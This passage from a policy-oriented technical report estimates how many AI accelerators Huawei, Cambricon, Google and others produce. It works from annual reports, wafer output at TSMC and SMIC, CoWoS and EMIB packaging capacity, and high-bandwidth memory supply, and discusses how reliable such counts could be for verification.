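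Smuggled memory will probably keep leaving some traces abroad, but it is a bad basis for counting chips because the quantities are unknown and the people involved are trying not to leave records.

### Cambricon publishes its numbers

Some Chinese AI chips are easier to count than Huawei's. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips and has SMIC make them, stated in its 2025 annual report that it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. Cambricon is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and has to report to its investors, whereas Huawei has no public shareholders.

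The totals cover all of Cambricon's products, including small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates the number of small chips from their revenue and subtracts it. They brought in 3.39 million yuan in 2025 at an estimated price of about 471 yuan each, which implies roughly 7,200 chips. The other 110,000 or so would be the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI accelerator.

The price of 471 yuan is doubtful. Epoch AI gets it by assuming that the gap between Cambricon's 2024 sales of all products, about 38,900 units, and its production that year, about 25,000, was all small chips. Some of those units could have been accelerators left over from earlier years. This hardly matters for 2025, because even if every unit sold had been a Siyuan 590, the total would be only about 7% higher. The estimates for Huawei differ far more, with the highest four times the lowest.

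Other evidence supports the Cambricon count. Cambricon's 2025 revenue from data-centre chips comes to about 58,800 yuan per Siyuan 590, slightly below the reported market price of 60,000–80,000 yuan, which would make sense if large customers got discounts. In 2024, its biggest customer accounted for 79% of revenue. Many people think that customer was ByteDance, which reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of the estimated total.

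The report is useful for a baseline inventory mainly because it gives both production and sales. In 2025, Cambricon made about 10,000 more units than it sold. Some of those were presumably finished accelerators in a warehouse, which a count based on sales would miss. The report doesn't give locations, though, and foreign inspectors would still have to decide whether to trust it.

Cambricon is also small. Its 110,000 chips are equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei made that year. Cambricon is growing quickly, with a reported target of 500,000 chips for 2026, but having good data on one company does little to narrow the range of estimates for China as a whole.

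Chips designed by China's internet companies are a bigger gap. According to Deng, TrendForce expects them to take 23% of the country's AI server market in 2026. They are both in-house and domestic, so counting them combines the problems of counting TPUs and Ascends. TrendForce's figure is a market share with no chip count, and Epoch AI's database omits these chips because the only Chinese designers it tracks are Huawei and Cambricon.

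## Wafer production as a substitute record

Every accelerator begins as part of a silicon wafer, whoever designs it and whoever uses it. That is true of Meta's MTIA 200 and Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which a count of high-bandwidth memory would miss, and of the chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. An analyst who knew how many wafers of each design a foundry had made could estimate the number of accelerators without any sales records:

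accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

| Factor | What it measures | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | finished wafers of one chip design | the foundry and its customer |
| Dies per wafer | complete dies that fit on a wafer | anyone who can measure the die |
| Die yield | share of dies that work | the foundry, and sometimes the customer |
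| Packaging yield | share of finished packages that work | the packaging company, and usually the customer |
| Dies per accelerator | logic dies in one package | anyone who can open one |

Outsiders can learn the size and number of the dies by taking a chip apart. They have to estimate the other factors, and the errors multiply. Epoch AI puts typical die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, so an analyst who knew the exact wafer count would still estimate 1.7 times as many accelerators at the top of that range as at the bottom.

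### How die size affects the count

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

The subtraction removes the incomplete dies around the edge. Advanced wafers are 300 mm across, and Epoch AI puts each of the Ascend 950's two compute dies at about 400 mm², so about 143 fit on a wafer. Excluding the outermost 3 mm, as Epoch AI does in its model, lowers that to about 137. The Ascend 910C's dies are larger, at about 665 mm², and the same calculation gives 77–80 per wafer. Morgan Stanley used 78 in a forecast described in Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

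Yield is much harder to estimate. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

die yield ≈ e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which is 137 mm², to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those chips work, the same defect density would give a yield of about 35% for a die the size of the Ascend 950's, 18% for one the size of the 910C's, and 12% for an 800 mm² die.

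The result depends heavily on the assumption that 70% of the phone chips work. At 60%, the yield for the Ascend 950's dies falls to about 23%, while at 80% it rises to 52% and the same wafers produce more than twice as many accelerators as at 60%. Morgan Stanley assumed that 30% of SMIC's 910B dies would work in 2025, well above the 18% that the phone chip's yield implies for a die of that size. Designers can also switch off a faulty part of a large die and use the rest, so the formula may underestimate the yield of large dies.

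### How many wafers TSMC makes

TSMC reports its wafer revenue by manufacturing process. The processes have names such as 3 nm and 5 nm, with smaller numbers for newer and denser ones. In the third quarter of 2025, 3 nm accounted for 23% of wafer revenue, 5 nm for 37% and 7 nm for 14% (TSMC, 2025).

Epoch AI divides the revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. TSMC's 3 nm revenue of $6.64 billion in that quarter corresponds to 332,000 wafers. The table shows the results for 2025, along with SemiAnalysis's estimates for 3 nm, which Epoch AI uses as a check.

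| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm wafers, from revenue | 3 nm wafers, SemiAnalysis | 5 nm wafers, from revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 244,000 | 215,000 | 442,000 |
| Q2 | 302,000 | 285,000 | 533,000 |
| Q3 | 332,000 | 300,000 | 617,000 |
| Q4 | 400,000 | 385,000 | 576,000 |
| Total | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | 2,168,000 |

The revenue method gives 4–13% more 3 nm wafers than SemiAnalysis does in every quarter. Epoch AI suggests that the difference may come from its use of a single price, because customers pay different prices and the average changes as TSMC introduces new versions of a process. It considers $17,000–22,000 a plausible range for the price of a 3 nm wafer. The 2025 total would be 1.5 million wafers at the lowest price in that range and 1.16 million at the highest.

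Even the published percentages are too coarse for finding a small chip programme. A reported 37% could be anything from 36.5% to 37.5%, so rounding alone could put the 5 nm wafer count for that quarter off by about 8,000 in either direction. That is enough wafers for up to about a million MTIA 200s.

### Epoch AI's model runs from chips to wafers

Epoch AI estimated these totals to find out how much of the world's supply each large AI chip designer uses. Its component model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It starts with the number of chips each company sold, mostly from the same sales database that contains the TPU and Trainium estimates, and converts them into wafers:

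wafers used = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The model calculates wafers from chips by reversing the formula that converts wafers to chips, halving the number of dies per wafer for a chip with two logic dies. The result therefore can't serve as an independent check on the number of chips. For example, the estimate of 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026 came from Broadcom's revenue forecast. The model converts those TPUs into wafers and assigns most of the wafers to the previous quarter. Converting the wafers back would return the same 441,000 TPUs. If Google had received 600,000, the model would show too few wafers for Google and count the missing ones in a leftover category with phone chips.

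A verifier would have to run the calculation in the other direction, starting with all the wafers TSMC made, subtracting those used for other products, and converting the rest into accelerators. The subtraction is the main weakness because AI chips use a small share of the wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025, up from about 7% in 2024. Phone chips and ordinary processors probably used most of the rest, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

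A shorter note by Epoch AI gives the share as about 12%. The two figures may differ only because they are shares of different totals. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' logic dies cost $7 billion in 2025, enough to buy about 400,000 wafers at $17,500 each. That is a little under 12% of the 3.4 million advanced wafers TSMC made, but slightly over 10% of the 3.8 million that Epoch AI estimates were made worldwide.

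Either way, about 3.4 million wafers went to uses other than AI chips. If a verifier's estimate of those uses were 5% too high, the error would be about 170,000 wafers, over 40% of the amount left for AI chips. In-house chips use even fewer wafers. Nvidia alone used 7.4% of the world's advanced wafers, which leaves only about 100,000 of the AI chip wafers for AMD, Google and Amazon together. The two estimates of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2025 differ by almost as much, 93,000 wafers.

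Counting from wafers has an advantage over counting from sales because it includes chips that nobody has bought. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000–700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of the year. A true wafer count would have included all of these chips, but Epoch AI's model starts from sales, so Epoch AI had to add them separately using Nvidia's accounts and press reports.

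It couldn't do the same for Google or Amazon. Their outside partners handle production, so unfinished chips don't appear in the two companies' accounts. Epoch AI warns that it probably understates how many components they use.

### A worked example for SMIC

Epoch AI's model doesn't cover Huawei, and its wafer totals leave out the 7 nm-class processes that SMIC uses for Ascend chips, but the same formula applies. If SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, or 60,000 a year, it would produce about 8.6 million dies a year at 143 dies per wafer. Each accelerator needs two working dies.

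| Die yield | Working dies a year | Chips before packaging losses | Chips if 20% of packages fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 60% | 5.1 million | 2.6 million | 2.1 million |

The chip counts at the two yields differ by 1.3 million, almost as many as Epoch AI's total estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. About 1.07 million of those are Ascend 950s. Assuming the same packaging losses, Huawei would need about 5,200 wafers a month to make the 950s at a 30% yield, or 2,600 at 60%.

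Pictures that seem to show the 950PR include what look like separate input/output dies beside the two compute dies. If SMIC makes the input/output dies on the same process, Huawei needs more wafers than this.

SMIC's published accounts are little help in estimating how many wafers Huawei gets. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but this figure doesn't separate Ascend wafers from its other production. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) breaks down revenue by use: 44% from consumer electronics, 17% from smartphones, 16% from computers and tablets, and the remainder from connected devices, industry and cars. The breakdown has no line for AI accelerators, although SMIC's co-chief executive named AI-related chips as one reason for the growth. If SMIC charged what TSMC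 charges for a 5 nm wafer, 5,000 wafers a month would bring in about $260 million a quarter, less than 9% of its $3 billion quarterly revenue.

### Conflicting estimates of SMIC's capacity

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on 7 nm-class and better lines by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these numbers conservative. But KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, published in February 2026, cites two people who put China's entire output of such wafers below 20,000, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

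Some of this gap could be the difference between the factories' capacity and their actual output. But 45,000 also seems too high. Tom's Hardware puts total capacity at 22 nm and below at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025. That includes 7 nm, so 45,000 would leave almost no capacity for the older processes.

Neither figure puts a tight limit on the number of Ascends. At a 30% yield, 20,000 wafers a month used only for the Ascend 950 would provide enough dies for about 5 million chips a year, and 45,000 would provide enough for over 11 million. Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would need only a single-digit percentage of its capacity to produce more than a million Ascend dies, and that memory would be the real limit.

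Analysts have also estimated the number of Ascend dies directly, but these estimates agree no better. Patel and colleagues' forecast for SMIC in 2025 works out at nearly 2.5 million dies. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000–650,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year.

Morgan Stanley's forecast was between them, but it is hard to interpret. Zafar reports it as 7,000 AI wafers a month for 2025. At 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, a full year at that rate would produce almost 2 million working dies. But the bank also forecast revenue of 58.5 billion yuan (Zafar writes million, which would mean only about 1,170 chips) at 50,000 yuan per chip. That implies 1.17 million chips, exactly the output of 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 wafers a month. The 7,000 was probably the monthly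 rate Morgan Stanley expected by the end of the year. Treating it as the average would overstate the number of dies by 68%.

JP Morgan's low number makes the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascends in 2025 somewhat easier to understand. If the department meant only chips with logic made in China, 600,000–650,000 dies would be enough for about 300,000 910Cs before packaging losses. For 2026, JP Morgan forecast 800,000–850,000 dies of about 700 mm². The same area of silicon would make roughly 1.4–1.5 million of the Ascend 950's smaller dies, enough for about 700,000–750,000 chips, or somewhat more because smaller dies have better yields. If JP Morgan is right, Huawei would need another source of logic dies to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.07 million, so memory may not be its only serious constraint.

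### Phone chips, rival designers and new factories

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin phone chips on the same lines as the Ascend. A teardown by SemiAnalysis found that the Kirin 9030 is about 140 mm² and uses SMIC's N+3 process, which the Ascend 950 also uses. About 450 of these phone chips fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, ten million Kirins require about 32,000 wafers, which could instead have produced about 800,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses.

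Phones are easier to count than accelerators because the public buys them, and an analyst can open one to see which chip it contains. But Huawei could change the split between phones and accelerators without building new capacity. Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascend had a low share of SMIC's capacity because small phone chips made more business sense. They also saw no strategic need for Huawei to keep making so many phone chips, since Chinese rivals such as Xiaomi can still get theirs from TSMC.

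Other AI companies want the same wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for these companies than chip design. Cambricon's 2026 target includes up to 300,000 of its large Siyuan 590 and 690 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Even an exact count of SMIC's AI wafers would therefore include wafers for chips other than Huawei's Ascends. This is a smaller problem for a count of all China's accelerators than for an estimate of Huawei's alone, but the national count would still require the size and yield of each company's dies.

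A count limited to SMIC will also become less complete. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has begun making 7 nm chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At a 30% yield, 3,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 770,000 Ascend 950s a year, even though that output is tiny compared with TSMC's 1.3 million wafers a month across all processes.

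Factories built for Huawei could add more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that one such factory would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. At full output, the three could surpass SMIC's comparable lines. Their ownership is unclear. Huawei denies planning its own factory, but Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and runs them. If they are right, the wafers would leave no record of a sale, and neither would memory that Huawei made itself.

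### Months in production and dies in storage

JP Morgan estimates that it takes eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend at SMIC. Tom's Hardware compares this with about three months at TSMC, but the two figures cover different amounts of work. 3DTested breaks them down:

| Stage | SMIC | TSMC, 7 nm-class |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the wafer | about 6 months | 90–100 days |
| Packaging | about 2 months, including module assembly | 30–60 days |
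| Total | about 8 months | about 4–5 months |

TSMC's three months cover only the wafer, which takes SMIC six months. The whole chip takes four or five months at TSMC and eight at SMIC. SMIC is slower partly because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC can use, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes.

This delay changes which year's wafers an analyst should count. Chips that Huawei finishes during 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, so SMIC's growth in the rest of 2026 will mostly affect how many chips Huawei finishes in 2027. For TSMC, Epoch AI counts finished wafers instead of wafer starts and assumes the accelerator ships ten weeks later, with a plausible range of 8–14 weeks. It therefore assigns about 77% of each quarter's chips to wafers from the previous quarter.

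Because of the delay, many chips will also be unfinished on the day an agreement begins. If SMIC starts 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, eight months of production contains enough working dies for about 860,000 accelerators at a 30% yield. A count of wafer starts would include all of them, though none would be in a data centre yet.

Dies can also go unused for much longer than eight months, as with those that Huawei stockpiled from TSMC or couldn't package for lack of memory. If Patel and colleagues are right, Huawei had obtained nearly 5.4 million dies from TSMC and SMIC by the end of 2025. Two years of chip production would have used about 2.5 million, leaving roughly 2.9 million, enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs before packaging losses. If JP Morgan's estimate of SMIC's output is right instead, only about a million dies would remain.

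A wafer-based count would list these dies as accelerators, but inspectors looking for those accelerators wouldn't find them. Leaving the dies out would also be risky, because Huawei could turn them into working chips once it had the memory.

### The industry once published wafer starts

Until 2012, the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics programme (SICAS) collected production figures from chipmakers and published quarterly totals. For the third quarter of 2007, Semiconductor Digest (2007) reported capacity for 2.10 million wafers of integrated circuits a week and 1.88 million actual wafer starts, or 89.6% of capacity. Most estimates for SMIC do not distinguish between capacity and actual wafer starts.

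The programme was voluntary, and it ended after its most important members left. TSMC, its Taiwanese rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya stopped taking part from the second quarter of 2011. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that comparisons with earlier quarters were no longer valid in most categories, though analysts could partly replace the missing data by adding the capacity figures that TSMC and UMC still gave investors.

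EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) explains why the companies left. TSMC considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process, to be trade secrets. UMC then withdrew because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry left in the survey, so the published total would have been its own figure. SICAS covered 88% of the world's capacity in the 1990s, 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left, and 57% afterwards. In February 2012 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group that published the report, discontinued it. In the same week, Intel and AMD confirmed that they had left a separate programme that pooled chip sales data.

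Nearly three years later, Jewell (2014) wrote in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* that there had been no reliable data on global capacity since. The industry association SEMI now sells a database, *World Fab Forecast*, with over 1,000 records of individual factories, including SMIC's. It lists each factory's capacity, process and type of product, which could help a verifier find production lines that a government had failed to declare. It would be less useful for counting chips, because a factory's capacity doesn't show how many wafers it made for each customer.

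Reviving SICAS in its old form wouldn't solve this either. It published totals for broad groups of products, so Google's wafers would have been mixed with Apple's even if every company had taken part. Pooling data protects trade secrets only when several companies of similar size contribute. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, so a published total for those processes would come close to revealing TSMC's own production, and TSMC left SICAS to avoid disclosing that.

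## Advanced packaging as a substitute record

A count of logic wafers includes dies that don't work, sit in storage or end up in phones. Counting at the next stage of production, advanced packaging, avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers.

### What a packaging wafer contains

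CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC starts with a separate silicon wafer that usually has only dense copper wiring on it. It places finished logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and cuts it into pieces called interposers. Each interposer goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. The memory needs thousands of short, tightly packed connections to the logic die, far more than an ordinary circuit board can provide.

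A wafer holds few interposers because each one has to extend under all of a package's dies and memory. A single die is limited to about 850 mm², the most a lithography machine can print at once. TrendForce puts the limit for CoWoS-S, the standard version, at 3.3 times that area. A square interposer of that size is about 53 mm across, and about 16 fit on a 300 mm wafer. At 5.5 times, the size Epoch AI gives for TSMC's largest packages in 2026, about nine fit. By comparison, a logic wafer holds about 143 of the Ascend 950's compute dies.

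The number of accelerators follows from a shorter formula than the one for logic wafers:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Die yield, the most uncertain factor in the logic wafer count, doesn't affect a count based on packaging, because TSMC tests the dies before packaging them. Packaging yields are also much higher. Epoch AI uses 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L, a more complex version that Nvidia adopted for its Blackwell chips. A headline by Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, suggests that the losses are now very small. An analyst who knew the number of wafers and the size of the interposers could therefore estimate the number of finished packages to within a few percent. Those packages would ship about eight weeks after entering the packaging line.

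Mistakes about other products also matter less when counting CoWoS wafers than when counting advanced logic wafers. Overestimating the non-AI uses of advanced logic wafers by 5% would make the AI total wrong by over 40%. Overestimating the remaining 13% of CoWoS capacity by 5% would introduce an error of about 4,000 wafers, less than 1% of what the four designers used.

Not every package is an accelerator. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for ordinary processors to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. Counting all of AMD's wafers as accelerators would then overstate the total.

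### Google's wafers and Broadcom's wafers

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 81,000 packaging wafers for Google in 2025 from its TPU count, so outside estimates of packaging can test that count. Global Semi Research, an analyst firm, estimated Google's demand at about 80,000 wafers. The industry site SemiWiki put Google's share of global demand at 13%, the same as Epoch AI, but that match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI also uses SemiWiki's figures for total capacity.

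JP Morgan's estimates are less reassuring:

| Designer or supplier | Year | Epoch AI, wafers | JP Morgan, wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD | 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD | 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google (Epoch AI) or Broadcom (JP Morgan) | 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google (Epoch AI) or Broadcom (JP Morgan) | 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

The two numbers are within about 8% of each other for Nvidia and AMD, which publish revenue from their chips. For Google, JP Morgan's number is 37% higher in 2024 and 19% higher in 2025. Epoch AI points out that JP Morgan groups the wafers by supplier, so Broadcom's total could include chips for other customers, such as Meta.

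Meta's chips probably account for little of the gap in 2024, though, because its main chip then, the MTIA 200, probably doesn't need CoWoS. Some of the extra wafers may have gone to ByteDance or into Broadcom's networking chips. If those uses don't account for the gap, Epoch AI's TPU count for 2024 is too low. At 16 packages per wafer, the gap of 19,000 wafers would be about 300,000 packages, or more if some were Google's smaller TPUs, since more of those fit on a wafer.

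Grouping wafers by supplier will cause larger errors from 2026, because Broadcom's wafers now include OpenAI's Jalapeño and Meta's newer chips, while some TPUs will appear under MediaTek. MediaTek expects $2 billion in revenue from its first data-centre chip, presumably Google's TPU 8t, with volume production starting in the fourth quarter (Liu's *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (2026)). An analyst who assigned all of Broadcom's wafers to Google and none of MediaTek's would make two opposite errors, which could cancel out and give the right total by chance.

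### How analysts estimate TSMC's capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth in between. Analysts put capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, which gives 600,000–690,000 wafers for 2025. The four designers' estimated use of about 560,000 wafers would be 81–93% of that total.

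The total also depends on the assumption of steady growth. If capacity had stayed flat for the first half of 2025 and then grown to the same year-end level, the total would have been only about 550,000 wafers, slightly less than the four designers are thought to have used.

TSMC discloses that advanced packaging made up about 8% of its 2025 revenue, according to TrendForce. TSMC's wafer revenue was about $29 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, 8% of a year's revenue would be roughly $9.2 billion. Epoch AI prices a packaging wafer at $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, so this revenue would correspond to 540,000–770,000 wafers if it all came from CoWoS, but some comes from other packaging methods. The range is consistent with the analysts' figures but doesn't narrow them.

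Forecasts for the end of 2026 have risen since mid-2025, when DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, expected 88,000 wafers a month. By March 2026, TSMC had raised its target to 125,000, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. In June, investors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) estimated 120,000–140,000, and in September AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000.

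TSMC expanded its plans during this period, so the early forecasts weren't necessarily careless. But an analyst still using 88,000 would estimate about 950,000 wafers for 2026, while one using 130,000 would estimate 1.2 million. Even at nine packages per wafer, the difference is over two million accelerators, more than all the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the first nine months of the year.

These numbers also describe TSMC's packaging capacity, and it may have packaged less than that. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% in the last. In many runs of its simulation, the designers used more capacity in the first quarter than TSMC had, which is impossible, so the quarterly shares are only a rough guide. The annual share is more reliable because usage exceeded capacity for 2025 as a whole in almost no runs.

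After subtracting the four designers' use, about 84,000 wafers remain for 2025, which is more than Google's share. Epoch AI warns that this remainder includes idle capacity and errors in the model as well as wafers used by other designers. At 16 accelerators per wafer, the full remainder would make about 1.3 million accelerators, but some packaging lines probably had spare capacity. Stocks of CoWoS-S packages reportedly built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained scarce.

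Capacity is a better guide to output during a shortage. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The shortage is also pushing customers towards other packaging companies, and a count of TSMC's wafers would miss the chips they package.

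### ASE and Amkor

DIGITIMES estimated that about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators would use "CoWoS-like" packaging from companies other than TSMC in 2025. For 2026, it forecast that such packaging would make up 28% of the combined capacity, or about 370,000 wafers.

ASE, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest chip packager. TrendForce's *ASE Buys NT$2.8B Zhunan Facility* (2026) relays a report that Amazon uses ASE's packaging for Trainium, but does not give the generation or volume. Morgan Stanley based its Trainium2 forecast on TSMC's packaging allocations, so the same method could now miss the chips that ASE packages for Amazon. AMD and Nvidia also use ASE's process for server processors, and Broadcom uses it for networking chips, so ASE's total would be a poor count of accelerators.

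ASE's volume still appears to be small. TrendForce reports that the company is targeting about $300 million in CoWoS revenue for 2026. At TSMC's estimated prices, that would pay for 18,000–25,000 wafers, enough for at most 280,000–400,000 accelerators at 16 per wafer. ASE may charge less than TSMC or do only part of the work on each wafer, in which case it would handle more wafers.

ASE's broader advanced packaging business is more than ten times larger. Lee reported for Reuters in April that its expected revenue was over $3.5 billion and that ASE's subsidiary SPIL is a major packager of Nvidia's AI chips. Some of the chips ASE packages probably also pass through TSMC's packaging lines, in which case adding the two companies' volumes would count those chips twice.

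This may be why estimates of outside capacity are so far apart. In June, the investors who estimated TSMC's capacity at 120,000–140,000 wafers a month put its packaging partners' new capacity at another 50,000–60,000. But the January estimates for ASE were just over 200,000 wafers for all of 2027, or about 17,000 a month. The June figure can be right only if other companies have far more capacity than ASE, or if it includes lines that do only some of the steps.

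Amkor, an American packaging company, also has orders from Nvidia, DIGITIMES reports, but their size isn't public.

### Intel's EMIB

Packages made with Intel's method, EMIB, would be harder to count in wafers because they have no interposer. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate wherever two dies need to connect. Kwon (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, reports that an 80 mm package has 12 bridges and a 120 mm one has 20. An analyst could count substrates instead, since each package needs one.

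Few, if any, of the accelerators that outside customers received in 2026 used Intel's EMIB packaging. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026), no named outside AI customer had reached volume production by June. At a briefing in December, Intel said it had begun the first batches for one customer using EMIB-T, a newer version that carries power through the bridges. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel did not name the customer or disclose the share of packages that work. Intel plans to increase production in 2027.

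Kwon also reports that Intel has shipped more than 150 million products using EMIB or Foveros, its method for stacking dies. That total is useless for counting accelerators because Intel has long used both methods in its own processors.

Google could change this quickly. It has reportedly ordered packaging for over three million TPUs in 2028, and *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) describes its move to EMIB as confirmed. In *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, Kuo (2026) expects the first such TPU in the second half of 2027 and warns that output will depend on the supply of substrates as well as on Intel. Microsoft has also agreed to use EMIB and was the first company to commit to it publicly, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). GeekRadar notes that the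 agreement doesn't specify a chip.

Counting only Intel's own factories could miss some of this production. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Intel had also set up EMIB at an Amkor plant in South Korea. TSMC is developing a process that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, with pilot production planned for mid-2027. Figures in wafers per month would then no longer cover all of TSMC's output.

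### Packaging in China

Packaging data would be especially useful for counting Huawei's accelerators, because they would show how many of its stockpiled dies had been made into finished chips. DIGITIMES reports that SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company, has orders from Huawei, but the number of packages isn't public.

China's largest packaging companies, JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, publish their revenue. That revenue can't be converted into a number of Chinese accelerators because it covers many kinds of chips, including the AMD processors that Tongfu has long packaged. There is no established public estimate of either company's AI packaging capacity comparable to the monthly figures for TSMC.

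Huawei wouldn't need much advanced packaging capacity. The Ascend 910C's two logic dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,300 mm². If they all sit on one interposer, about 18 packages would fit on a wafer. If a fifth of packages fail, the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 30,000 wafers, or 2,500 a month, roughly 2% of TSMC's capacity. One company could handle this with a few production lines, and outsiders might not notice if it assigned those lines to Huawei instead of another customer.

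The lack of public data probably has more to do with incentives than with technology. Investors follow TSMC's packaging capacity closely because it limits sales at several listed American companies, and TSMC's suppliers and customers talk to analysts in many countries. By contrast, a Chinese packager that disclosed how many Ascend chips it handled could attract US sanctions and would help foreign governments find weak points in Huawei's supply chain.

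Even a leaked wafer count for Huawei would be harder to interpret than one from TSMC. Huawei's packaging failure rate is uncertain, and the same wafers would produce 29% more working accelerators at a 10% failure rate than at 30%. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, but Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Fewer packages would then fit on a wafer, and each would have more parts that could fail.

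## High-bandwidth memory as a substitute record

Packaging data are good for TSMC but almost absent for China. Data on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could cover more of both, because Chinese chip designers have bought most of their HBM from the same companies as everyone else. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). All three are publicly listed, so their financial reports give analysts some information about nearly all the world's HBM.

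HBM is also made almost exclusively for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Designers usually publish how much HBM each accelerator has, since customers care about it.

### From gigabytes to accelerators

The calculation is simple if the analyst knows how much HBM went into accelerators:

accelerators = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

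Memory makers report dollars, so the analyst first has to divide their revenue by a price per gigabyte.

The amount of HBM per accelerator and the computing power that comes with it both vary a lot. The last column of the table shows how many H100-equivalents 1,000 GB of HBM would support for each type of chip.

| Chip | HBM per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
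| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1.0 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 288 GB | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 216 GB | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 0.78 | 6.1 |
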